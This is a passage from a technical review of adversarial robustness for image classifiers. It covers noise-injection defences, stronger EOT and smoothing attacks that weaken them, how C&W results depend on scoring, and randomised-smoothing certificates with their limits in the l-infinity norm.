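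Habibi and colleagues' strongest attack on the oscillatory network reused adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the oscillatory network's gradients. It left 70.6% accuracy, 6 points less than randomised AutoAttack. They accept that AutoAttack doesn't give the worst case and that stronger attacks may lower the score further. A version with the randomness switched off scored 76.8%, so fresh noise isn't what protects the network in their tests. Their comparison lists DiffPure at 71.3% under randomised AutoAttack, far below the 88% that Lucas and colleagues measured, although the settings may differ.

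Square alone is a poor test of a noisy network. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) defend specifically against attacks like Square by multiplying all the logits by a random factor before returning the scores. This never changes which class has the highest score, so the decision boundary doesn't move. Yet they report that it improves robustness against Square by up to 80%, because the attacker can no longer tell whether a change has helped. It doesn't protect against an attacker who uses only the labels.

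Noise may do better if the defender shapes it to match the attacks. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured how attacks change a layer's activations and added Gaussian noise with the same pattern of correlations. They worked mainly with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Against APGD with a budget of 0.16, this noise gave 33% accuracy, compared with 4% for uncorrelated noise of the same overall strength. (Their text gives 55% at almost the same budget, but that is the figure they report elsewhere for a budget of 0.10.)

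Adversarial training still did better under PGD at a budget of 0.1, with 74% compared with 57% for the shaped noise. Preble and colleagues took their attacks from a standard software library and don't mention EOT. If they didn't use it, each step followed the gradient for a single draw of the noise, and attacking the noisy network with EOT could only widen adversarial training's lead. They also found that stronger noise helped against gradient-based attacks but not against Square, which suggests some of the noise's benefit came from disrupting the attacker's gradients.

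## Trainable noise combined with adversarial training

In most of the defences so far, researchers chose the noise level by hand. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) lets the network learn how much noise to add in each layer while training it on PGD examples. Randomised adversarial training, which appeared the following year, also combines the two defences but keeps the noise at a fixed strength. If noise and adversarial training protect against different attacks, a network that learns to use both should do well against both PGD and C&W.

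### How the network learns its noise level

Parametric noise replaces each value v in a layer with

v + α · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's values, and α is a coefficient that the layer learns. With α at 0.1, the noise varies a tenth as much as the values themselves. The defender can add it to the input, the activations or the weights. Rakin and colleagues mostly used the weights, with one coefficient per layer and a starting value of 0.25. The result is a single-draw classifier.

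They trained the weights θ and the coefficients α together:

min over θ, α of ½ E[ L(f(x), y) ] + ½ E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the noisy network and ε is 8/255. Half of the loss comes from clean images and half from adversarial ones, which the defender makes with seven steps of PGD while the noise is on. For a given draw of the noise, the loss changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can adjust α like any other weight.

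### Why ordinary training removes the noise

For weak noise, the average loss is roughly

E[L] ≈ L₀ + ½ α² s² T

where L₀ is the loss without noise, s is the standard deviation of the layer's values, and T adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction the noise can take. There is no first-order term because the noise is as often positive as negative. The slope of the average loss with respect to α is then αs²T. Near a minimum of the training loss the curvature is normally positive, so gradient descent lowers α at every step until almost no noise is left.

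*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expansion for noise of a fixed strength. With fixed noise, training can reduce the extra term only by flattening the loss, which is one reason to expect noise to make a network more robust. If the network learns α, training can reduce the term more easily by switching the noise off.

Rakin and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, every coefficient was below 0.01, and PGD reduced accuracy to zero. With adversarial training, the coefficients in the first five layers were between 0.05 and 0.77, while the other 15 were at most 0.033.

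In the 2019 conference version of *Parametric Noise Injection*, He, Rakin and Fan explain the larger coefficients as a balance that training finds between too much noise, which lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and too little, which does nothing to regularise the network. A less flattering explanation is that the noise also disrupts the PGD attack that makes the training examples. Each step of the attack follows the gradient for one draw of the noise, so a larger α can lower the training loss simply by making those examples weaker.

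One of their experiments fits the second explanation. When they made the training examples with the noise off, so that it couldn't disrupt the attack, 19 of the 20 coefficients fell to 0.006 or less. The remaining one rose to 5.9, probably because its gradients exploded, and the network reached only 71% accuracy on clean images. This failure in one layer makes the experiment inconclusive.

Ahmadreza Jeddi and colleagues report in *Learn2Perturb* that the average noise in a parametric-noise network drifts towards zero even with adversarial training, so the result depends on when the defender stops training. Their method adds noise to the activations and alternates between updating the weights and the noise levels. The objective also includes a reward for noise, proportional to √θ, where θ is now a noise level. The slope of √θ is 1/(2√θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so the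 reward raises the noise most strongly when it has almost gone. They gradually reduce the reward during training so that the noise levels can settle.

### Switching the noise off

Rakin and colleagues tested each trained network under PGD both with and without its noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | Adversarial training | Parametric noise, on | Parametric noise, off |
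|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1 | 43.5 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

The ResNet-20 beat ordinary adversarial training by almost 7 points with the noise on, but was almost 8 points worse with it off. The result was similar wherever the noise was placed. Of the seven network sizes tested, only the ResNet-56 did better than adversarial training with its noise off.

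Turning off the noise is a fair test of Rakin and colleagues' claim that the noise regularises the network and so makes it more robust, but not of the defence as a whole, because the network learned its weights with the noise on. Without the noise, the weights were mostly less robust than those from ordinary adversarial training, but more accurate on clean pictures at all seven network sizes (85.5% against 83.8% for the ResNet-20). We would expect this combination from training on weaker attacks. Giving clean pictures half of the loss could have the same effect if the baseline trained only on attacked ones.

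Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on random self-ensemble, which puts a noise layer before every convolution and averages the network's scores over many random draws of the noise. The method does not use adversarial training. A network trained with noise but tested without it did worse against weak C&W attacks than one trained and tested with noise. Adding noise only at test time was far worse, with about 20% accuracy on clean images, so the network has to be trained with the noise.

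When Ye and colleagues removed the noise from their newer defence, it likewise became less robust than its frozen starting network. In a control experiment closer to parametric noise, they trained the whole network and the added functions together from scratch, with input noise. The resulting network scored 46.0% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 47.0% for adversarial training without noise.

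### The defence against the charge of obfuscated gradients

Rakin and colleagues saw that the drop in accuracy without noise invited an obvious objection: the noise might be hiding the gradient from the attacker instead of making the network robust. They replied with a checklist based on the work of Athalye and colleagues, who had listed five common signs of obfuscated gradients:

- one-step attacks work better than iterative ones
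- black-box attacks work better than white-box ones
- attacks without a distance limit don't always succeed
- random sampling finds adversarial examples
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker

Rakin and colleagues report that parametric noise shows none of these signs. PGD beat the one-step attack FGSM, examples transferred from another network were much weaker than white-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They didn't run the random sampling test, arguing that it applies only when gradient attacks fail. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps. Accuracy levelled off at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training. They argued that if the gradients had been misleading, the longer attack would eventually have broken the defence.

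That last argument is weak because an attack that follows a new noisy gradient at every step, with a constant step size, can keep moving around a good perturbation without settling on it. Accuracy under the attack would then also level off, but at too high a value. Attacking with EOT would test this directly.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without parametric noise, and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. With EOT, the attack averaged the gradient over 25 noise draws at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for noise on the weights with one coefficient per layer.

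| Budget | Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 82.9 | 65.4 | – |
| 2/255 | Parametric noise | 83.2 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 78.1 | 50.9 | – |
| 4/255 | Parametric noise | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

At the larger budget, the noisy network's lead of almost 10 points became a deficit of more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tried 16 combinations of network, budget and type of parametric noise, some on a vision transformer with all 1,000 classes. In all 16, the noisy network beat adversarial training under plain PGD but lost to it under PGD with EOT.

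These results also undermine another argument in the 2019 version. He and colleagues write that a method that mainly regularises the network should improve accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, and that parametric noise does so. The networks that Popovic and colleagues trained did this under plain PGD, but averaging the gradients removed the gain in accuracy under attack. Their clean accuracy rose while their robustness fell, as in the CIFAR-10 networks with the noise off.

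### Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 evidence is more mixed. Jeddi's team attacked both defences with PGD averaged over 80 draws, and accuracy fell only from 49.4% to 48.7% for parametric noise and from 56.1% to 53.3% for their own method. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), networks with a parametric noise layer at the input were 59% accurate under a 50-step attack with EOT, compared with a published 46% for PGD training under a 20-step attack. The 46% comes from other researchers' networks, so the difference may not be due to the noise alone.

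*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* describes a stronger attack. At each step, the attacker makes 16 slightly noisy copies of the current image, computes the gradient at each copy for 16 draws of the network's noise, and follows the average of all 256 gradients. Averaging over the copies smooths out bumps in the loss, which EOT alone can't do. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks.

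| Attack, with 16 draws per gradient | Parametric noise | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 49.4 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps, smoothed | 34.8 | 47.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps, smoothed | 13.7 | 18.2 |

The 10-step results without smoothing match Jeddi's figures to the decimal, which is unlikely if the networks were retrained, so the results may have been copied. The 100-step results matter more. Jeddi's team measured 43.9% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a short PGD attack, and the accuracy of such networks changes little with more PGD steps. If that holds here, the 100-step results imply that both noisy defences are far less robust in l-infinity than adversarial training alone.

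It also explains why Jeddi's team saw so little difference with 80 draws. The standard attack in *Learn2Perturb* takes seven steps, too few for a better gradient to help much.

A third defence shows how easy it is to misuse the checklist. In *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020) trained a network to add correlated noise just before its last layer, without adversarial training. They report 71.4% accuracy under PGD with 50 draws, and say that the network passes all five tests. For the black-box test, they compared PGD with an attack that changes a few pixels. But their results also include the black-box Square attack, which left 49.0% accuracy, while a stronger version of PGD left 71.2% at the same budget. The defence therefore fails the second item on the checklist, because a black-box attack beat PGD. The same researchers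 later developed the smoothing attack, which reduced this network's accuracy to 37.6%.

### C&W scored by distance

Rakin and colleagues write that C&W should succeed against any defence, so they report the average l2 distance it needed.

| Network | Undefended | Adversarial training | Parametric noise, 2018 | Parametric noise, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 0.12 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.95 ± 0.02 |
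| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 2.39 | 2.63 | 2.62 ± 0.04 |

Parametric noise made no difference on the wide ResNet-20 but increased the distance by about 10% on the ResNet-18. Rakin and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger networks, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

The attack, run with κ = 0, was also very short. It used nine rounds of the search for c with ten gradient steps per round, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 10,000. Brendel and colleagues found a median distance of about 0.75 with C&W on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which is a third of the averages here. A more thorough attack would probably have found much closer adversarial examples.

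The published settings don't seem to allow these distances. Ten steps of Adam at the stated learning rate of 0.0005 can change a pixel value by about 0.005. Over 3,072 values, that gives an l2 distance of less than 0.3, which is enough for the undefended networks but not for the others. Either one of the settings is misprinted or the distances are on a different scale.

Noise can bias the comparison in either direction. Misleading gradients make the attack end farther from the original input than necessary, which makes the noisy network look more robust than it is. Lucky noise draws can make the attack record too short a distance, which has the opposite effect. A 10% difference is too small to interpret without knowing the size of these two errors.

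### C&W scored by accuracy

Liu and colleagues instead measured accuracy under C&W at fixed values of the constant c, and they adapted the attack to the random noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 27.0 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Random self-ensemble | 90.0 | 86.1 | 67.2 | 34.8 |

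A low value of c makes the attack favour small perturbations over successful ones, so high accuracy at c = 0.01 partly reflects a weak attack. With c large enough, the attack defeated every defence tested. Still, the distances are also evidence for the noise. An average distance of 0.21 was enough to fool the undefended network more than 99% of the time, but only about 20% of the time with random self-ensemble.

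The adversarial training in the table is a weak baseline because it used the one-step FGSM attack. When Liu and colleagues compared their defence with PGD adversarial training under l-infinity distance, adversarial training did slightly better but took about ten times as long to train. Rakin and colleagues likewise describe random self-ensemble as good against C&W but poor against PGD, listing its accuracy under PGD at 40%, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training on a different network. The comparison by Araujo and colleagues shows the same asymmetry, and it also uses accuracy as the score for C&W.

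In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi's team cite the finding by Araujo and colleagues and try to confirm it. They ran C&W for up to 1,000 steps per round, let c range from 0.001 to 10 billion, and raised the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 5. Adv-BNN, in the fourth column, is an adversarially trained network that draws its weights from a learned distribution.

| κ | Adversarial training | Parametric noise | Adv-BNN | Learn2Perturb |
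|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 49.1 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 34.8 |

(Eustratiadis and colleagues reprint most of these figures, with the 0.8 as 0.08.)

At κ = 0, *Learn2Perturb* kept 83.6% accuracy, almost all of its 85.3% on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell at higher κ, as we would expect if the noise was undoing examples that lay close to the decision boundary. Parametric noise lost half of its accuracy by κ = 1 and nearly all of it by κ = 5. Jeddi's team, who ran this test, note that κ matters a great deal for random defences. But κ sets how far the wrong class must lead in the network's scores, not how far the picture must change, so a network whose scores vary more between noise draws can resist a higher κ without forcing the attacker to change the picture any further.

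The apparent benefit of parametric noise on a ResNet-18 depends on how C&W is scored. Adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.12 to 2.39, and the noise added another tenth. In accuracy at κ = 0, however, adversarial training alone scored zero, and adding the noise raised it to 66.9%. The networks came from different teams and the attacks used different numbers of steps, but adversarial training alone scores zero because the attack has no distance limit.

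The accuracies also contradict the reported checklist results. Jeddi's team write that *Learn2Perturb* passes all five tests and that none of the random defences they studied has obfuscated gradients. But the third sign on the list is that an attack without a distance limit sometimes fails, and their C&W attack failed on more than four fifths of the pictures. PGD with a huge budget may well reduce the same network's accuracy to zero, as it did for the other two defences. If so, the C&W result measures how poorly that attack works against noise.

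## What noise can guarantee: randomised smoothing

When an attack fails against a noisy network, an evaluator can't tell whether the network is robust or the attack is weak. A smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, removes this doubt within a known l2 distance of the original. No adversarial example exists within that distance, so C&W, DDN and any future attack must fail there.

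### The theorem and its worst case

The formula for this distance comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value and gives each noisy copy to a base classifier, usually a neural network. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer at every point closer to the picture than

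R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

in l2 distance. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With s = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would suit the attacker best. Take two classes, A and B, and a perturbation δ. All the defender knows is that the base classifier answers A on a share pA of the noisy copies of the original picture x. The attacker would like the points labelled B to be those that become much more likely when the noise is centred on x + δ instead of x. For a noisy copy z, the ratio of the two densities is

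exp( δ·(z − x)/s² − ‖δ‖²/(2s²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier therefore answers B for everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to have probability pA, that boundary must lie at a distance s · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the picture by δ towards it lowers the probability of A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/s )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than s · Φ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, the same argument limits how far the runner-up's probability can rise, and R is the distance at which the two limits meet.

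When s is 0.25, a picture 0.58 from a flat boundary keeps its label on 99% of noise draws, and the theorem gives that distance exactly. If the boundary curves, the nearest adversarial example may be farther away than R. But a defender who knows only pA and pB can't claim a larger radius, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities for which that perturbation changes the answer.

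The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Other methods for proving robustness work through a network layer by layer or solve an optimisation problem about its weights. In 2019 none of them could handle a network large enough for ImageNet. Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for smoothing with Gaussian noise, but with smaller radii.

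Adversarial training has no comparable theorem, and Araujo and colleagues call the lack of formal guarantees its main weakness. Attacks on an adversarially trained network give an upper bound on its robustness curve, but nothing gives a useful lower bound. For a smoothed classifier, the lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

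### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class. They then classify another 100,000 and count how often that class appears. From the count they calculate a value that pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and they use one minus this value for pB. If the value for pA is above one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

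The guarantee can therefore fail with a probability of up to 0.1% for each picture. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, the defender should expect at most ten false radii. If a picture's certified radius is correct, a C&W run that returns an adversarial example within it must contain a mistake, such as testing the example on too few noisy copies.

Sampling also limits how large a radius the defender can certify. Even if all n copies get the same label, pA might be slightly below 1, and the 99.9% limit is 0.001^(1/n). For s = 0.25 this gives:

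| Noisy copies | Largest radius the test can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the certified radius than the one before. In the worked example, if 99% of 100,000 copies get the same label, the test certifies a radius of 0.57 instead of 0.58. With 1,000 copies at the same percentage, it certifies about 0.49.

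### Why the guarantee is weak in l-infinity

To get a guaranteed l-infinity radius from an l2 radius on CIFAR-10, the defender must divide by √3072, or about 55. The l2 radius of 0.58 becomes 0.0105, or 2.7/255, which is a third of the usual budget of 8/255. The largest radius in the table, 0.95, becomes only 4.4/255.

Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. With pA at 0.99, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Few pictures stay recognisable enough under that much noise for pA to reach 0.99. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels. At a standard deviation of 1, the median picture got no certified correct label.

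### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so its guarantee covers an l2 ball. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions might give equally natural guarantees in other norms. Three papers from early 2020, each under different assumptions, found that no distribution does this for l-infinity, at least in high dimensions.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows any noise distribution that doesn't depend on the image. It requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top class's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than g. Shifting the noise by any permitted perturbation must then change the probability of any event by at most g.

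In l-infinity, the hardest perturbations to hide change every pixel value by +ε or −ε. Each has an l2 length of ε√d in d dimensions, and at least d/2 of these perturbations (up to a few unchanged pixels) are at right angles to one another. The noise has to be wide enough to hide a shift of roughly that length in all those directions at once. Adding up the directions gives

average noise variance per pixel ≥ (ε²d/800) · (1 − g)/g²

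so the standard deviation has to grow with √d. For l2 perturbations the corresponding limit doesn't grow with d. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in l2 and dividing by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do in l-infinity.

"Almost" allows for a large constant, because the proof doesn't try to minimise the 800. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and g = 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of only 0.09, which a network can easily tolerate. Gaussian noise would need about 2.6 for the same guarantee. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the formula requires 0.61, which is a real obstacle. The theorem describes how the required noise grows with dimension, and on its own it doesn't rule out a much better distribution for pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10.

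Kumar and colleagues make narrower assumptions and get a tighter result. They consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation s. They also assume that the defender computes the radius from pA and pB alone. If pA is at least one half, no such certificate in l-infinity can exceed

s/(2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB )

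The proof uses an attacker who adds the same small amount ε to every pixel value. This moves the sum of the pixel values by εd, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only s√d. A base classifier that uses only the sum will therefore change its answer once ε is around s/√d.

With s = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, this limit is 8.1/255, three times the 2.7/255 that Gaussian noise certifies. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it is only 1.7 times the Gaussian radius. Another noise distribution could therefore improve on Gaussian noise by a modest factor, but none removes the dependence on √d.

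Uniform noise gives far weaker guarantees than Gaussian noise. If the noise on each pixel value is uniform between −b and b, the largest l2 radius guaranteed for every base classifier is below 2b/√d, and the largest l-infinity radius is below 2b/d, whatever the label probabilities. This is because the noisy copies fill a cube, and a tiny shift of every pixel moves most of the cube's volume outside its old position. For a standard deviation of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the limits are 0.016 in l2 and 0.07/255 in l-infinity.

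The network with the highest C&W score (53%) in the February comparison by Araujo's team used uniform noise, so turning it into a smoothed classifier would have given it almost no l2 guarantee. The network may still be more robust than that guarantee would show, because the limits on such guarantees describe the worst possible base classifier.

Kumar and colleagues also found that, at a fixed standard deviation, the shape of the noise barely affected how often CIFAR-10 networks classified noisy images correctly. The 8-point gap in clean accuracy between the two noisy networks in the February comparison therefore probably comes from a difference in noise strength.

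The most general of the three results is in Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It covers every noise distribution, including one chosen separately for each picture. If the defender uses only the probabilities of the labels, smoothing can't certify more than trivial accuracy beyond an l-infinity radius of the order of 1/√d. Yang and colleagues point out that Kumar's team cover only certain families of noise, and that Blum's team show only that the noise must be large, which is indirect evidence that the classifier must fail. To certify useful accuracy at larger radii, a defender would have to use more information about the network than its label probabilities.

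Uniform noise is useful for l1, the norm that adds up the absolute changes. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 55% accuracy at an l1 radius of 0.5 with uniform noise, compared with 48% for the best earlier method, which used Laplace noise. At a radius of 4, the figures were 25% and 14%.

#### Larger pictures

All these limits hold the noise level fixed while the dimension grows. Cohen and colleagues argue that a defender can add stronger noise to larger pictures, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of each other's information. Enlarging a picture from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 16. Averaging the block cuts the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of 4, so the defender can use noise four times as strong and still recover the small picture. The l2 radius then grows by a factor of 4, as does √d, so the l-infinity radius stays the same.

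Kumar and colleagues tested a related effect by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. At a standard deviation of 0.12, larger pictures had larger certified radii, even in norms where the formula divides by a power of d, because the networks handled the noise better. The effect disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so √d is 7 times as large, and the median certified radius in high norms fell by nearly that factor. People usually collect larger pictures for harder tasks, where the extra pixels are used to tell more classes apart.

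### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

The certified radius depends on how reliably the base classifier recognises noisy pictures, so better training can raise it without changing the theorem. Cohen and colleagues trained on pictures with Gaussian noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined the noise with adversarial training in l2. Araujo's team later credited this paper with randomised adversarial training.

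Their attack differs slightly from EOT in its usual form, which averages the loss over the noise. They average the network's probability for the true class first and take the logarithm afterwards:

maximise over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of − log E[ F(x + δ + η) ]

Here F is the probability that the base classifier gives the true class, and η is the noise. Suppose one attacked picture gets a true-class probability of 0.9 on half the draws and one in a million on the rest, while another gets 0.3 on every draw. The average loss is 7.0 for the first picture and 1.2 for the second, so EOT favours the first. But the average probability is 0.45 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second does more damage to a classifier that averages probabilities. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks on the average loss and found them ineffective.

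For training, Salman and colleagues estimated the average from one to eight noise draws and used the same draws at every step of the attack, which made the attack more stable. They then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the attacked picture. Using ordinary adversarial training on the base classifier and then smoothing it gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because ordinary adversarial training prepares the network for attacks on single pictures, not on the vote.

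The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The networks in the last row were also trained on ImageNet and extra unlabelled images.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Noise and l2 attacks | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 24 | 16 |
| Noise, l2 attacks and extra data | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 25 | 16 |

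On ImageNet, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. Each figure comes from the best network at that radius, and no single network was best at every radius. A defender must choose one noise level in advance and will do worse at the other radii.

Salman and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues with their new method, using up to 128 draws per gradient. The attack left those networks with lower accuracy than Salman and colleagues could certify for their own. Unlike most comparisons of defences, this one would hold under a stronger attack, which could only lower the accuracy of the older networks and couldn't take the new ones below their certified level.

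In the February comparison, adding l2 adversarial training to noise changed almost nothing, but Salman and colleagues gained about 15 points at most radii with the same two ingredients. This casts more doubt on the February result. A fault in that experiment, or settings that made its training attacks useless, now looks more likely than a general failure of the combination.

The February limit of 0.83 falls between two columns of the table. At that distance, the best adversarially trained smoothed classifier without extra data has a certified accuracy of between 38% and 48%. Under PGD, the single-draw networks with noise kept 34% and 36%, and l2 adversarial training kept 52%. The networks differ in design, and the smoothed classifiers benefit from a vote. But the 52% is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower, while the certified accuracy holds against every attack within the limit,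 including C&W.

The same table also implies a guarantee in l-infinity, because an l2 radius of 1.75 covers every CIFAR-10 perturbation within 8/255. At this usual l-infinity budget, 24% of the pictures therefore have a certified correct label. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, but this figure is not certified. At the much smaller budget of 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2%, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The best earlier certified result was 63.8%, from another smoothed classifier.

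These certified accuracies date from 2019 and aren't the current best. One way to reach higher accuracies is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the guarantee also covers a denoiser followed by an ordinary network. The network then needs no special training, and Yang and colleagues credit Salman and others with introducing the first provable defence of pretrained models in 2020. Diffusion models suit this role because they learn to remove Gaussian noise. DiffPure uses one to clean a single noisy copy, but this gives no certificate without the vote.

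### What the guarantee costs

Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, with the noise level that worked best at each radius:

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67 | 57 | 57 | 44 |
| Certified accuracy | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Noise level s | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

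A defender who wants any guarantee at a radius of 3 therefore has clean accuracy 23 points lower than one who accepts a radius of 0.5. For scale, an l2 perturbation of 1 could turn one value from black to white or change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each.

Certifying a picture with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one graphics card of the time. Predicting without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, though the network still had to run 100 times for each prediction.

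The classifier also abstains when the vote is too close. For prediction, Cohen and colleagues use a statistical test that returns a class only if it clearly leads the runner-up, with at most a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong winner. On ImageNet with s = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit the test by pushing a picture towards a tie. In the worked example, assuming only two classes and the worst possible base classifier, a perturbation of nine tenths of the certified radius lowers the true class's probability from 99% to 59%. The theorem guarantees that the true class would still win a long enough vote, but with 100 copies the test abstains more than 90% of the time. C&W with κ at zero searches for points where the classes are tied, so a smoothed classifier will mostly abstain on its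 examples.

If abstaining is undesirable, the defender can certify a smaller radius within which the lead stays large. In the same example, the true class keeps at least 75% of the votes up to a distance of 0.41, and 100 copies are then enough to decide the vote about 97% of the time. An evaluator should state whether an abstention counts as a success for the attacker, because this affects the distance at which C&W succeeds.

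#### Single-draw classifiers

Most of the noisy networks that researchers have tested with C&W answer from a single noise draw, and the certificate doesn't cover them. In the worked example, a single-draw classifier gets the unaltered picture wrong 1% of the time. In the worst case, it errs on 9% of draws at a distance of 0.25 and on half of them at 0.58. The defender can limit the probability of an error at each distance but can't rule errors out at any of them, so an attacker who can resubmit a picture will eventually see one.

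Pinot and colleagues bound the average accuracy that a single-draw classifier can lose, and show how this bound leads to a certificate when the defender takes a vote. Let ε be the most that a permitted perturbation can change the probability of any label. If the top label leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, its probability can fall by ε and the runner-up's can rise by ε without changing the winner. With s = 0.25 and label probabilities of 99% and 1%, this argument certifies an l2 radius of 0.33. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues certifies 0.58 from the same probabilities, because it also uses the fact that a label's probability can't fall as quickly from 99% as from 50%.

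## Adversarial training against several norms at once

Besides adding noise, a defender can protect a network in more than one norm by training on attacks in each, as Araujo's team did for l-infinity and l2 with MAT. Most later work adds l1, and the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1.

### Why robustness in one norm can cost robustness in another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a simple task in which no classifier can withstand both l-infinity and l1 attacks. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

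x₀ = y with probability p₀, otherwise −y

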